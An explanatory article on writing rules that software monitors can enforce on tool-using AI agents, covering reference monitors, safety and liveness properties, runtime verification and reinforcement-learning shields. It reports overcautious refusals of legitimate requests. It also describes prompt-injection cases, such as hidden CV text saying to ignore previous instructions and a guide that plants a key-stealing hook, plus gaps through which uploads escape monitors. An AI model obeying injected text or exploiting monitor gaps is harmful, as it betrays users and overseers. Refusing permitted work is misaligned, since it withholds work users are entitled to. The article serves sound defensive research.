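# Writing Enforceable Safety Invariants for Open-Ended AI Agents

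## What is a safety invariant, and why is it hard to write one for an open-ended agent?

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of a system's run. Engineers have long written such conditions for machines with a narrow job, such as the rule that a lift must not move while its doors are open, whatever floor the passengers want. Now that language models act through software tools, researchers are trying to write similar conditions for AI agents and have ordinary software enforce them, so that the model's bad decisions are not carried out. This is harder for a general-purpose assistant because, while a lift's designer knows every move the lift can make, someone writing rules for the assistant knows neither the tasks that users will set nor most of what its tools can do.

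### How an agent works

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent in *Sapien* as a large language model paired with tools, which are functions that fetch information, such as the text of an email, or change something, such as the balance of a bank account. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, does everything else.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.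 A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

An agent's trace is the sequence of tool calls and results in one run. No tool acts until the harness runs the call, so the harness is an obvious place to put a check. A weakness of this design is that whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a stranger's email, goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions.

### The inventory rule

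Suppose a company lets an agent work in a folder that holds a confidential inventory of the company's servers. The agent may read the inventory to run checks on the company's own machine. It may also upload status reports to GitHub, the code-hosting site, but it must not upload the inventory.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere use this case to introduce their monitor in *Tether* (2026). The case has three commands. The first uploads a harmless report. The second overwrites the report with the inventory but keeps the report's file name. The third is identical to the first. A correct monitor has to allow the first command and refuse the third, because the report file contains the inventory by then. Since the two commands have the same text, the monitor needs the history of earlier commands to distinguish them.

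Stated as an invariant, the rule is that the content of the inventory has not left the machine at any point in any trace. If a trace is a sequence of events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the invariant is a test that every initial stretch e₁, …, eᵢ must pass. This makes it a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. A monitor enforces the invariant by checking, before the harness runs each call, whether the trace would still pass with that call added, and refusing the call if it would not.

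An agent that does nothing satisfies the inventory rule, so the invariant does not ensure that any report gets uploaded. Tiffany and colleagues state the same limitation of their own monitor. If a malicious message persuades the agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no forbidden call for the monitor to refuse.

### Where bad actions come from

An attacker can cause some bad actions through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack can work because the model predicts the next piece of text from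 all the text it is given and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. In the inventory case, a comment in a downloaded code file could tell the agent to attach the inventory to its next report.

Developers have made such attacks less likely to succeed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in August 2026 OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05 percent of attempts when it addressed the model directly. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool results succeeded in 3.77 percent. An attacker who can leave the same text on thousands of pages does not need a high success rate. Even a test that finds no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, as OpenAI cautions about its own alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a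 later model.

An agent can also take bad actions without an attacker. Over a long task it may drift from its goal, misread a tool's output or improvise a workaround that nobody wanted. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. An agent writing about a failing server might likewise paste the whole inventory into its report to be thorough. The harness receives the same kind of upload request whether an attack or a mistake caused it, so a rule about uploads can be enforced without identifying the cause.

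### Asking the model and checking the model

The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it into the prompt. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The developer asks the model to comply, so compliance depends on the same component the rule is meant to restrain. Baracaldo contrasts this with hard enforcement, in which deterministic software applies the rule at a point the agent cannot bypass. Software can enforce a ban on deleting a database this way, but it cannot reduce flattery this way, because nobody has an exact test for flattery. A developer who wants less of it has to rely on methods that work only some of the time.

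Stating the rules in an agent's prompt does help. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in simulated workplaces with rules such as a limit on the size of a transfer. Half of the requests were legitimate, and an attacking model wrote the other half to provoke violations. With no rules in its prompt, the agent made a forbidden call in more than 98 percent of the hostile episodes. With the rules in its prompt, that figure fell to between 13 and 15 percent, but the agent also refused about 9 percent of the legitimate requests. The violation rates come from deliberately hostile requests, so they do not describe ordinary use. The results do show that a capable model can break rules stated in its prompt and also refuse legitimate requests.

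A monitor outside the agent can give firm guarantees only if its verdicts follow from coded rules. A language model used as the monitor still makes mistakes. The one Shang and colleagues trained for this purpose let a violation through in about 8 percent of hostile episodes and blocked something in 6 to 7 percent of legitimate ones.

The standard account of such a monitor is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on a problem with shared computers: people with different security clearances used the same machine, and one of them might be hostile. That user already had legitimate access and could run programs of their own, which is also a fair description of an agent under an attacker's influence. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data,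 devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the monitor can switch the protection off.
- The system must invoke it on every access. Any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

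Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time failed them. On a Honeywell computer running the operating system GCOS III, hardware checks kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with those checks suspended. GCOS III itself could not count as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

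Agent software is prone to similar gaps. Bolin writes that the sandbox for Codex's shell commands does not cover external tools that users connect, which must provide their own safeguards. A monitor running only in that sandbox would not detect an upload made through one of those tools. Conversely, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos* that a monitor placed at the list of declared tools detects the call that starts a script but not what the script then does.

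Anderson's conditions cover the enforcement mechanism but don't determine which rules it should enforce. His monitor consulted a table that listed the kinds of access each user was allowed for each resource. Such a table could allow the agent to read the inventory and to send data to GitHub, both of which the company wants, but it would have no entry for sending the inventory's contents to GitHub. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a rule language for agents, makes the general point that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy, the set of rules it applies.

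### Two kinds of error

A monitor can let harm through or block a legitimate action (a false positive). How often it makes either error depends heavily on how the invariant is worded.

A loose version of the inventory rule would forbid uploading the file with the inventory's name. This would block no honest reports, but it wouldn't stop anyone who copies the file first, because the last of the three commands refers only to the report.

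A strict version of the invariant forbids all network access once the agent has read a sensitive file. Sistla and colleagues mention this invariant as one that a policy author might want to prove. It stops the agent from sending out the copied inventory, but it also blocks every honest report that the agent finishes after running its checks, and producing those reports was half the purpose of the job.

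A rule against uploading any file into which inventory data has flowed falls between the two. It gives the right result for all three commands, but the monitor now needs a record of where data has gone, and that record is approximate. If a script reads the inventory and then writes a file, the monitor of Sistla and colleagues treats the file as containing inventory data, even when the script wrote something unrelated. The model's own context causes more trouble, because once the model has read the inventory, anything it writes might repeat part of it. A cautious monitor treats all of that text as confidential and so blocks the upload of even a new report that contains only the words "all checks passed", which makes the middle wording almost as restrictive as the tight one. A more relaxed monitor would let the model retype the inventory line by line.

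Even with perfect tracking, the original rule would be unclear. For example, a report that three servers need updates draws on the inventory, but the company may or may not want to publish it. Someone has to decide, because the rule doesn't specify whether such reports are allowed.

Hempel and colleagues measured how refusing doubtful actions affects a coding agent's ability to complete tasks. Their monitor allows an action immediately when it can confirm from its policy that the sources and destinations involved are trusted, and passes doubtful cases to a separate judge, by default a language model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office-type tasks, the full system and an agent with no defence each completed more than 80 percent of the tasks when no attack was under way. When the researchers made the monitor refuse all doubtful actions instead, completion fell to 42.7 percent. Attack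 success stayed the same within the noise of repeated runs, so the extra refusals did not measurably improve safety.

### What "open-ended" adds

If an agent had a single known task, an author could keep adjusting the rule's wording until both errors were rare. This isn't possible for a general-purpose agent, first of all because nobody knows the task in advance. Tiffany and colleagues compare two requests to the same assistant. One user asks it to refund the person who sent money last week, and another asks it to summarize an inbox. Sending money is the purpose of the first task but would be theft in the second. A fixed rule must either permit transfers, which lets a thief use an email to try to steal money during the inbox summary, or forbid them, which prevents the refund. The only purpose the developer knows in advance is that the agent should do what its user asks, and no useful rule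 follows from that.

The tools are open-ended too. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model types. A single command can start a script that reads files and opens network connections, and Sistla and colleagues note that its effects are hard to predict from the text. Running the command to find out may leak the secret before the monitor can react. Anderson made a similar distinction in 1972. He judged that the technology of the time could support a secure system that only answered database queries, provided the machine did nothing else, but he found no existing system that anyone could certify as secure once users could write and run general programs.

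Invariants are also hard to write because no one has fully modelled the agent's environment. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a code repository. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a change to the code's history. Ordinary projects do this routinely, but in their example an attacker wrote the guide, and the hook tries to steal a private key. The monitor can't detect this when the agent writes the file, because the evidence appears only when the hook runs. A monitor that must allow or block the write immediately will either break legitimate set-ups or leave the malicious script in place.

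Sources that the rules treat as reliable can also fail. Suppose a rule allows email only to addresses that the agent has looked up in the company directory. *Agenra* warns that if an attacker has altered the directory, the lookup can return the attacker's address, and the monitor will approve the message because it follows the rule.

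## Which rules can a monitor enforce at all?

A monitor that refuses tool calls can stop an agent from uploading the inventory, but it cannot make the agent answer a customer. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) formalizes this intuition in a theorem about all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break the policy. These mechanisms include firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor. They have a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input.

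### Three conditions

In Schneider's theory, a trace is any finite or infinite sequence of steps. Infinite traces are included because some programs run with no planned end. An agent corresponds to the set T of all the traces it could produce, and a policy P is a yes-or-no test on such sets, so P(T) is true when the agent as a whole complies. Most rules concern one run at a time, but Schneider defined policies on sets because some security policies compare runs, and he wanted to cover everything people ordinarily count as a security policy.

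Suppose now that a monitor enforces P. It observes only the trace under way, so its verdict cannot depend on any other trace. There must therefore be a test p for single traces, such that the agent complies exactly when each of its traces passes:

P(T) ⇔ p(t) for every t in T

The monitor also has no access to the future. Take a policy that accepts "pay, then send a receipt" but rejects a trace that ends after the payment. When the agent asks to pay, the receipt may or may not follow, and the agent might crash in between. The only sure way to prevent the rejected trace is to refuse the payment, which rules out the accepted trace too. So if a monitor can enforce a policy, that policy must reject every continuation of a finite trace u that it rejects:

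if p(u) is false, then p(uv) is false for every continuation v

Finally, the monitor has to step in at some particular moment. Consider a rule that the agent must not retry a failing command forever. Any finite number of retries complies with it, and only the infinite trace is a violation, so there is never a step at which to intervene. A limit of 50 retries doesn't have this problem. In general, writing t[..i] for the first i steps of t:

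if p(t) is false, then p(t[..i]) is false for some finite i

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. This implies Schneider's theorem, which states that a monitor limited to observing and halting can exactly enforce only safety properties.

The rule against endless retries is a liveness property, meaning that any finite trace can still be continued in a way that complies. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) cite an older theorem that every property of single traces combines a safety property and a liveness property. The theorem is useful for reading rules written in plain English. For example, in "Pay only approved suppliers, and send a receipt for every payment", a monitor can enforce the safety half, about suppliers, but not the liveness half, about receipts.

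A safety property can sometimes replace part of a liveness requirement. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. Until the service is provided, a monitor can block every other action by the seller, so the seller cannot take the money and move on to other business. But the seller can still stop acting altogether, and no monitor of this kind can prevent that.

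### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes these monitors as automata, machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples enforces "no Send after FileRead", a simpler version of the strict inventory rule that forbids network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The automaton has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts every step. A FileRead moves it to "file read", where it accepts every step except a Send.

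Here is the automaton at work on a short agent trace:

| Proposed step | State before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send "starting the checks" to a colleague | no file read | allowed |
| Read the inventory | no file read | allowed; state becomes "file read" |
| Run a check on the local machine | file read | allowed |
| Send "all checks passed" to the colleague | file read | halted |

The automaton needs only one bit of memory to treat the two Sends differently. The bit records whether the agent has read a file, and the monitor can discard the rest of the trace.

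Schneider's monitor halts the program, whereas an agent's harness usually refuses the call and lets the model try something else. Schneider points out that also allowing a monitor to respond this way does not change which policies it can enforce. He also shows that several automata running side by side enforce all their policies together if any one of them can halt the program. Rule authors can therefore write and check each rule separately.

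Some rules require a monitor to store more than one bit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents, using an email and payments assistant as its running example. One rule in the example caps the amount the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A monitor can enforce this by keeping a daily total for each recipient and refusing any transfer that would take the total over the cap.

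The automaton works only if its definition of Send covers every way a program can send a message. There may be many, some of them obscure, and Schneider notes that the policy writer has to find them all. This is hard when the agent has a shell.

The last row of the trace illustrates another of his warnings. If policy A is stronger than policy B, meaning that B permits everything A permits, then a monitor for A also enforces B. "No Send after FileRead" therefore enforces the rule against sending out the inventory, provided the definitions of Send and FileRead are complete, but it also blocks "all checks passed". A monitor that permits nothing enforces every safety policy, so a proof that a monitor prevents all violations is not enough to show that anyone would want to use it.

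Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, use a definition of enforcement that deals with this. A monitor must be sound, meaning that everything it outputs complies with the policy, so no violation is missed. It must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves a compliant trace unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one, which rules out false positives. Under this definition, the properties that halting monitors can enforce are essentially the safety properties, provided that a program can compute whether a finite trace complies and that the policy allows doing nothing.

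### Things a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider proved that every policy a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. His example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a wait that was too long. A monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

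Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this difference into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules that look much alike:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request.

The monitor can enforce the login rule. It can't prevent failures or clock ticks, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule. After a request and three ticks, the system still complies because the delivery could come before the next tick. If the tick comes first, the system breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent the tick. It could refuse the original request, but then it would also block requests that the system was going to serve on time.

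Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three requirements. Every violating trace must begin with a finite trace that ends in a preventable action and that no continuation can make compliant. A program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one. Finally, the empty trace must comply, because the monitor starts before any action has occurred.

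A monitor can prevent an agent's tool calls, but it can only observe the clock, an incoming email or a user's change of mind. Many useful rules involve both kinds of event and can still be enforced. For example, Ray's assistant must send nothing further after the user revokes its access. The monitor doesn't control the revocation, but it does control every later attempt to send, which is all the rule requires. A monitor usually can't enforce rules about what the outside world must do by a certain time.

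Software can sometimes apply this test before anyone deploys a rule. If the author writes the rule as a finite automaton, an algorithm can always decide whether it is enforceable and, if so, software can build the monitor from it. The same holds for the temporal logics that Basin and colleagues consider, but if a formula contains time limits, the test's memory use can grow exponentially with the formula's length. For automata that also have a stack, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A monitor would need a stack for a rule such as "after a failure, undo all earlier steps in reverse order".

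### Holding actions back

A monitor can overcome some of Schneider's limits if it can do more than allow or refuse an action. Ligatti and colleagues study edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert one it did not attempt.

Suppose every batch of database changes must end with an entry in an audit log. A halting monitor has to refuse the first change, because a change without an audit entry is not yet compliant. An edit automaton buffers each change and lets the program continue as if the change had taken effect. When the program writes the audit entry, the monitor releases the whole batch. If the program never writes the entry, none of the changes happen. Databases have long used the same technique for transactions.

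Ligatti and colleagues show that this works for what they call renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor can release its buffered actions each time the trace becomes compliant, so if that keeps happening, every action is eventually released. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties. "Every file the program opens, it eventually closes" is not one, because a program might always open the next file before closing the last. Such a program obeys the rule, but it always has a file open, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever.

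The technique works only if the program doesn't need the action's real effect immediately. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. If a program has to read the reply to a message before its next step, the monitor can't hold the message back, because then no reply would come. Much of an agent's work is like this, since the model's next call depends on the result of the previous one.

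An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray proves that a monitor which must decide before each irreversible call cannot enforce this policy. It cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and if it refuses the payment, it breaks runs in which the confirmation would have come. Such monitors can enforce exactly the safety policies that their stored state can represent, except the policy that allows nothing at all.

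Ray's result assumes that the monitor correctly evaluates every condition in its rules. That is reasonable for checking whether a recipient has reached the cap, but less so for another of the assistant's rules, which forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. This rule is a safety property, but only a fallible classifier can decide whether a message contains personal data, so the guarantee can be no more reliable than the classifier.

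### Rules that compare runs

Schneider requires that each trace be judged against the policy on its own, which excludes some ordinary requirements. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of traces a hyperproperty. They give the example of a limit on the average response time over all runs. Whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others were, so a single trace isn't enough to judge whether the limit was met.

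Secrecy is the most important case. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret bit and nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every trace except those in which it outputs the secret bit leaves only traces that were acceptable before, but the smaller system always reveals the secret. Removing traces can never break a safety property, so blocking is a safe response to doubt in Schneider's setting, but it can violate this kind of secrecy rule.

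The inventory rule can therefore mean two things. It could mean that no recorded chain of copying leads from the inventory to an upload. This is a safety property, and a monitor that tracks data can enforce it, with some false positives. The rule could also mean that outsiders must learn nothing about the inventory from the agent's behaviour, which is a hyperproperty. An agent that copies nothing might still violate this second version by uploading its report early when the company has few servers and late when it has many.

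Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, examine this problem with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why they are busy at other times. Two weeks could have the same free slots, but with a busy slot that is a confidential job interview in one week and an ordinary meeting in the other. If the assistant offers Wednesday in one week and Thursday in the other because of the interview, its offers depend on something it was not supposed to reveal. Yet both offers are for free slots, and neither message contains anything confidential.

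A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot catch this. The rule requires any two runs with the same permitted information to disclose the same things, so no single run can break it alone. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, and it detects no violations. This holds whatever method the monitor uses, including a very capable language model. Pandey and colleagues also gave nine language models an example of such a violation. The models almost always approved the individual actions, but flagged the problem when they could see both runs together.

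One option is to accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message once the assistant has read the reasons. The other is to compare runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that if a violation always involves at most k runs, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. This gives engineers a way to verify such rules. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the specification languages and monitoring methods developed since.

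Language models complicate the comparison because they can give different answers to the same input. A difference between two offers might be due to chance, so Pandey and colleagues conclude that comparing runs can yield only statistical evidence of a leak. None of the six agent guardrails they surveyed compares runs. Somebody also has to specify exactly which information the purpose permits and which differences in output matter, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this can take considerable judgement.

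### From formulas to verdicts

Drawing automata by hand is tedious for all but the smallest rules. In runtime verification, an author instead writes a formula, and software translates it into a monitor. The formula is usually in linear temporal logic, which adds a few time operators to ordinary logic. "G p" means that p always holds, "F p" means that p eventually holds, and "p U q" means that q eventually holds and p holds until then.

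Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that a monitor needs three verdicts because LTL and TLTL formulas describe infinite traces, while a monitor only ever has the finite beginning of one. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise.

They illustrate this with a program that must not start new threads before it has finished initialising. The same formula, with the names changed, would forbid an agent to send anything before a person approves:

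¬send U approve

While the agent only reads files, the verdict is "not yet known". If it sends something before getting approval, the verdict becomes "violated" and stays that way. If the approval comes first, the verdict becomes "satisfied", and the monitor can stop checking this rule.

To build the monitor, the software constructs one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. For each state, it checks whether the automaton accepts any infinite continuation from there. During a run, the first automaton shows whether the formula can still turn out true, and the second shows whether it can still turn out false. If both are possible, the answer is "not yet known". The software then merges the two automata and removes redundant states. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which would make it useless, but the formulas people write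 seem to produce much smaller monitors. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 formulas from a collection of real specifications. For the 54 that could produce a definite verdict, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula.

The other 43 produced a monitor with a single state, whose only output is "not yet known". A standard example is G(request → F grant), which requires the system to grant every request eventually. After any finite trace, the system might still grant every request or might ignore the next one forever. Almost half the formulas in a collection of real specifications were like this, which suggests that people naturally write requirements that no finite observation can settle.

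In an earlier paper, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the uncertain verdict in two to make it more informative. For the request rule, the monitor reports "possibly false" while any request is waiting and "possibly true" when the system has granted every request. This still doesn't enforce anything, but it shows which obligations are open when a run ends.

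A monitor can sometimes reach a definite verdict on a rule that it cannot enforce. For example, "F report" requires the agent to report eventually. A monitor can detect that the agent has satisfied this rule but never that it has violated it, so it never has grounds to block an action. Similarly, the approval formula uses "U", which requires the approval to happen. An agent that waits forever for an approval that never comes therefore violates the formula, but no monitor can detect this. A monitor can enforce only the safety half of the formula, that nothing goes out before approval.

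Researchers now apply these methods to agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check recorded tool calls from sources that include 36,700 published AgentDojo runs. MonPoly's logic can express time limits and refer to data, so one rule can cover every recipient or file. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) also handles unreliable judgements, using four verdicts so that an uncertain judgement cannot produce a definite refusal.

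### Six rules for an agent

The table below applies these results to six rules that a company might write. It assumes that every message, payment and transfer passes through the monitor, and that the monitor checks one run at a time and can only allow or refuse each action. The rules on revocation and daily transfers come from Ray, and the scheduling rule is adapted from Pandey and colleagues. The rewordings are enforceable, but each guarantees less than the original rule because an agent can satisfy it by stopping.

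| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it? | Why, or in what form |
|---|---|---|
| After the user revokes access, send nothing further. | Yes | The monitor observes the revocation and can refuse every later send. |
| Transfer no more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day. | Yes | A counter for each recipient and day shows whether the next transfer would exceed the cap. |
| Reply to every customer within 60 seconds. | After rewording | The monitor cannot stop the clock. It can enforce "take no more than 20 other steps while a customer is waiting". |
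| Send a receipt for every payment eventually. | After rewording | A missing receipt might always come later. The monitor can enforce "after a payment, do nothing else until the receipt has gone out". |
| Finish the user's task eventually. | No | Any unfinished run might still succeed, and refusing calls does not get the work done. |
| The assistant may read why a slot is busy, but its offers must not depend on the reason. | No | The violation lies in the difference between runs. The monitor could refuse access to the reasons, but the rule allows the assistant to read them. |

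## How does shielding keep a learning agent safe, and what if its model of the world is wrong?

Schneider's monitors block a step when it would break a rule. For a rule such as "the battery must never run out", this can be too late, because by then the robot may already be too far from its charger. A shield is a monitor that also blocks every action that could make a later violation unavoidable. Software computes the shield from a model of the agent's surroundings.

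Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step. Over time, it adjusts its strategy for choosing actions to increase its total reward.

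Early in training, the agent tries actions more or less at random, including dangerous ones. A designer can penalize crashing, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from that, whereas a shield restricts the agent's actions from the first step.

### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The controller opens and closes the inlet valve, and it should learn to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They build the shield in four steps:

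1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, and software translates it into an automaton. For the valve, the automaton has to count the seconds since the last switch.
2. The designer describes the tank with a second automaton. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. This model leaves out energy use, because energy has no bearing on the rule.
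3. Software combines the two automata, so that each combined state records both the water level and the recent history of the valve. The result is a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any water level the model permits and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if it never reaches a forbidden state.
4. Software solves the game by removing states. It first removes the forbidden ones, then every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states whatever the environment does.

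The shield for the tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

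### A robot, a battery and a charger

A small example that can be solved by hand shows how states are removed. A cleaning robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end. Cells 1, 2 and 3 are one, two and three steps from the charger. At each step, the robot either moves one cell or stays in place and cleans. Either action uses one or two units of charge, depending on the floor. The battery holds ten units and refills at the charger. The rule is that the battery must never be empty, even when the robot reaches the charger.

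| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 units left in any cell | The next step may use two units. |
| 2 | 3 or 4 units left in cell 2 or 3 | After the next step, the robot will still be away from the charger and may have only 1 or 2 units. |
| 3 | 5 or 6 units left in cell 3 | After the next step, the robot will be in cell 2 at best and may have only 3 or 4 units. |

A fourth round removes nothing. The robot therefore needs at least three units in cell 1, five in cell 2 and seven in cell 3. The shield allows an action if the robot would still meet the minimum for its new cell after losing two units.

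Suppose the robot is in cell 2 with six units left and the learning algorithm proposes moving to cell 3. A monitor that checked only the next state would allow the move, because the robot would still have at least four units. The shield refuses it, because the robot might arrive in cell 3 with four units, get back to cell 2 with two and run out in cell 1. The violation would come at the third step, but the shield can be sure of preventing it only by refusing the first. It can't stop the battery from draining, so it has to keep the robot from going too far.

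This shield never lets the robot clean cell 3. At best, the robot reaches cell 2 with eight units, and one more step could leave it with six in cell 3, which requires seven. If steps nearly always use one unit, the shield leaves a third of the corridor uncleaned to prevent a shortfall that would hardly ever happen.

### Offering a menu or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can come before the agent's decision and give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the decision and replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

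A menu keeps unsafe actions out of the learning process, but the learning algorithm must be able to choose from a list that changes at every step. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a correcting shield works with any algorithm. It even works with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed strategy.

When the shield corrects an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the action it proposed. Suppose the robot proposes cell 3 and the shield sends it back to cell 1. The designer can penalise the proposal, which teaches the agent to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that the final strategy will contain no unsafe choices. The designer can instead give the proposal the reward for going back, but then the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with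 safe actions. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

In an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Some agents submitted a ranking of three actions, and the shield picked the first safe one. These agents found the best route when they weren't penalized for rejected actions. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse routes.

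In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface and left the score unchanged. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment, but the tasks were simulated, and the researchers could write down an accurate model of whatever affected safety.

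### Allowing a small risk

A designer who knows how likely the bad outcomes are can be less strict. Suppose each of the cleaning robot's steps has a 10 percent chance of using two units and otherwise uses one. Going from cell 2 to cell 3 and then straight back to the charger takes four steps. A robot that starts with six units runs out if at least two of those steps use two units, and the probability of this is

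1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052

| Charge in cell 2 before going on to cell 3 | Chance of running out |
|---|---|
| 6 units | 5.2% |
| 7 units | 0.37% |
| 8 units | 0.01% |

The worst-case shield forbids all three trips, including the one that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use such probabilities to relax the shield. For each action, their software computes the lowest possible chance of an eventual violation, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows an action a if

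δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the designer. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0.5, it also allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. Jansen and colleagues warn that a strict setting restricts exploration and can leave the agent with a poor strategy, because it never discovers what the blocked actions were worth. They therefore designed the shield so that δ can change while the agent is learning.

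This relative test suits situations such as driving in traffic, where every action carries some risk. It doesn't help the cleaning robot, because turning back from cell 2 with six units is completely safe. The lowest risk is therefore zero, and no risky action can pass unless δ is also zero.

Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, uses a fixed limit instead and allows any action whose risk is below it. At a limit of 5 percent, the shield forbids the trip to cell 3 with six units but allows it with seven. At 0.1 percent, it allows the trip only with eight. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones.

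In one test, an agent in a small grid world had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10 percent chance of slipping sideways. Some agents trained with a shield that limited risk to 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and others trained without a shield. The results were averaged over five runs of each setup. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid world with a patrolling opponent, the shield allowed no risk and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agents soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the opponent.

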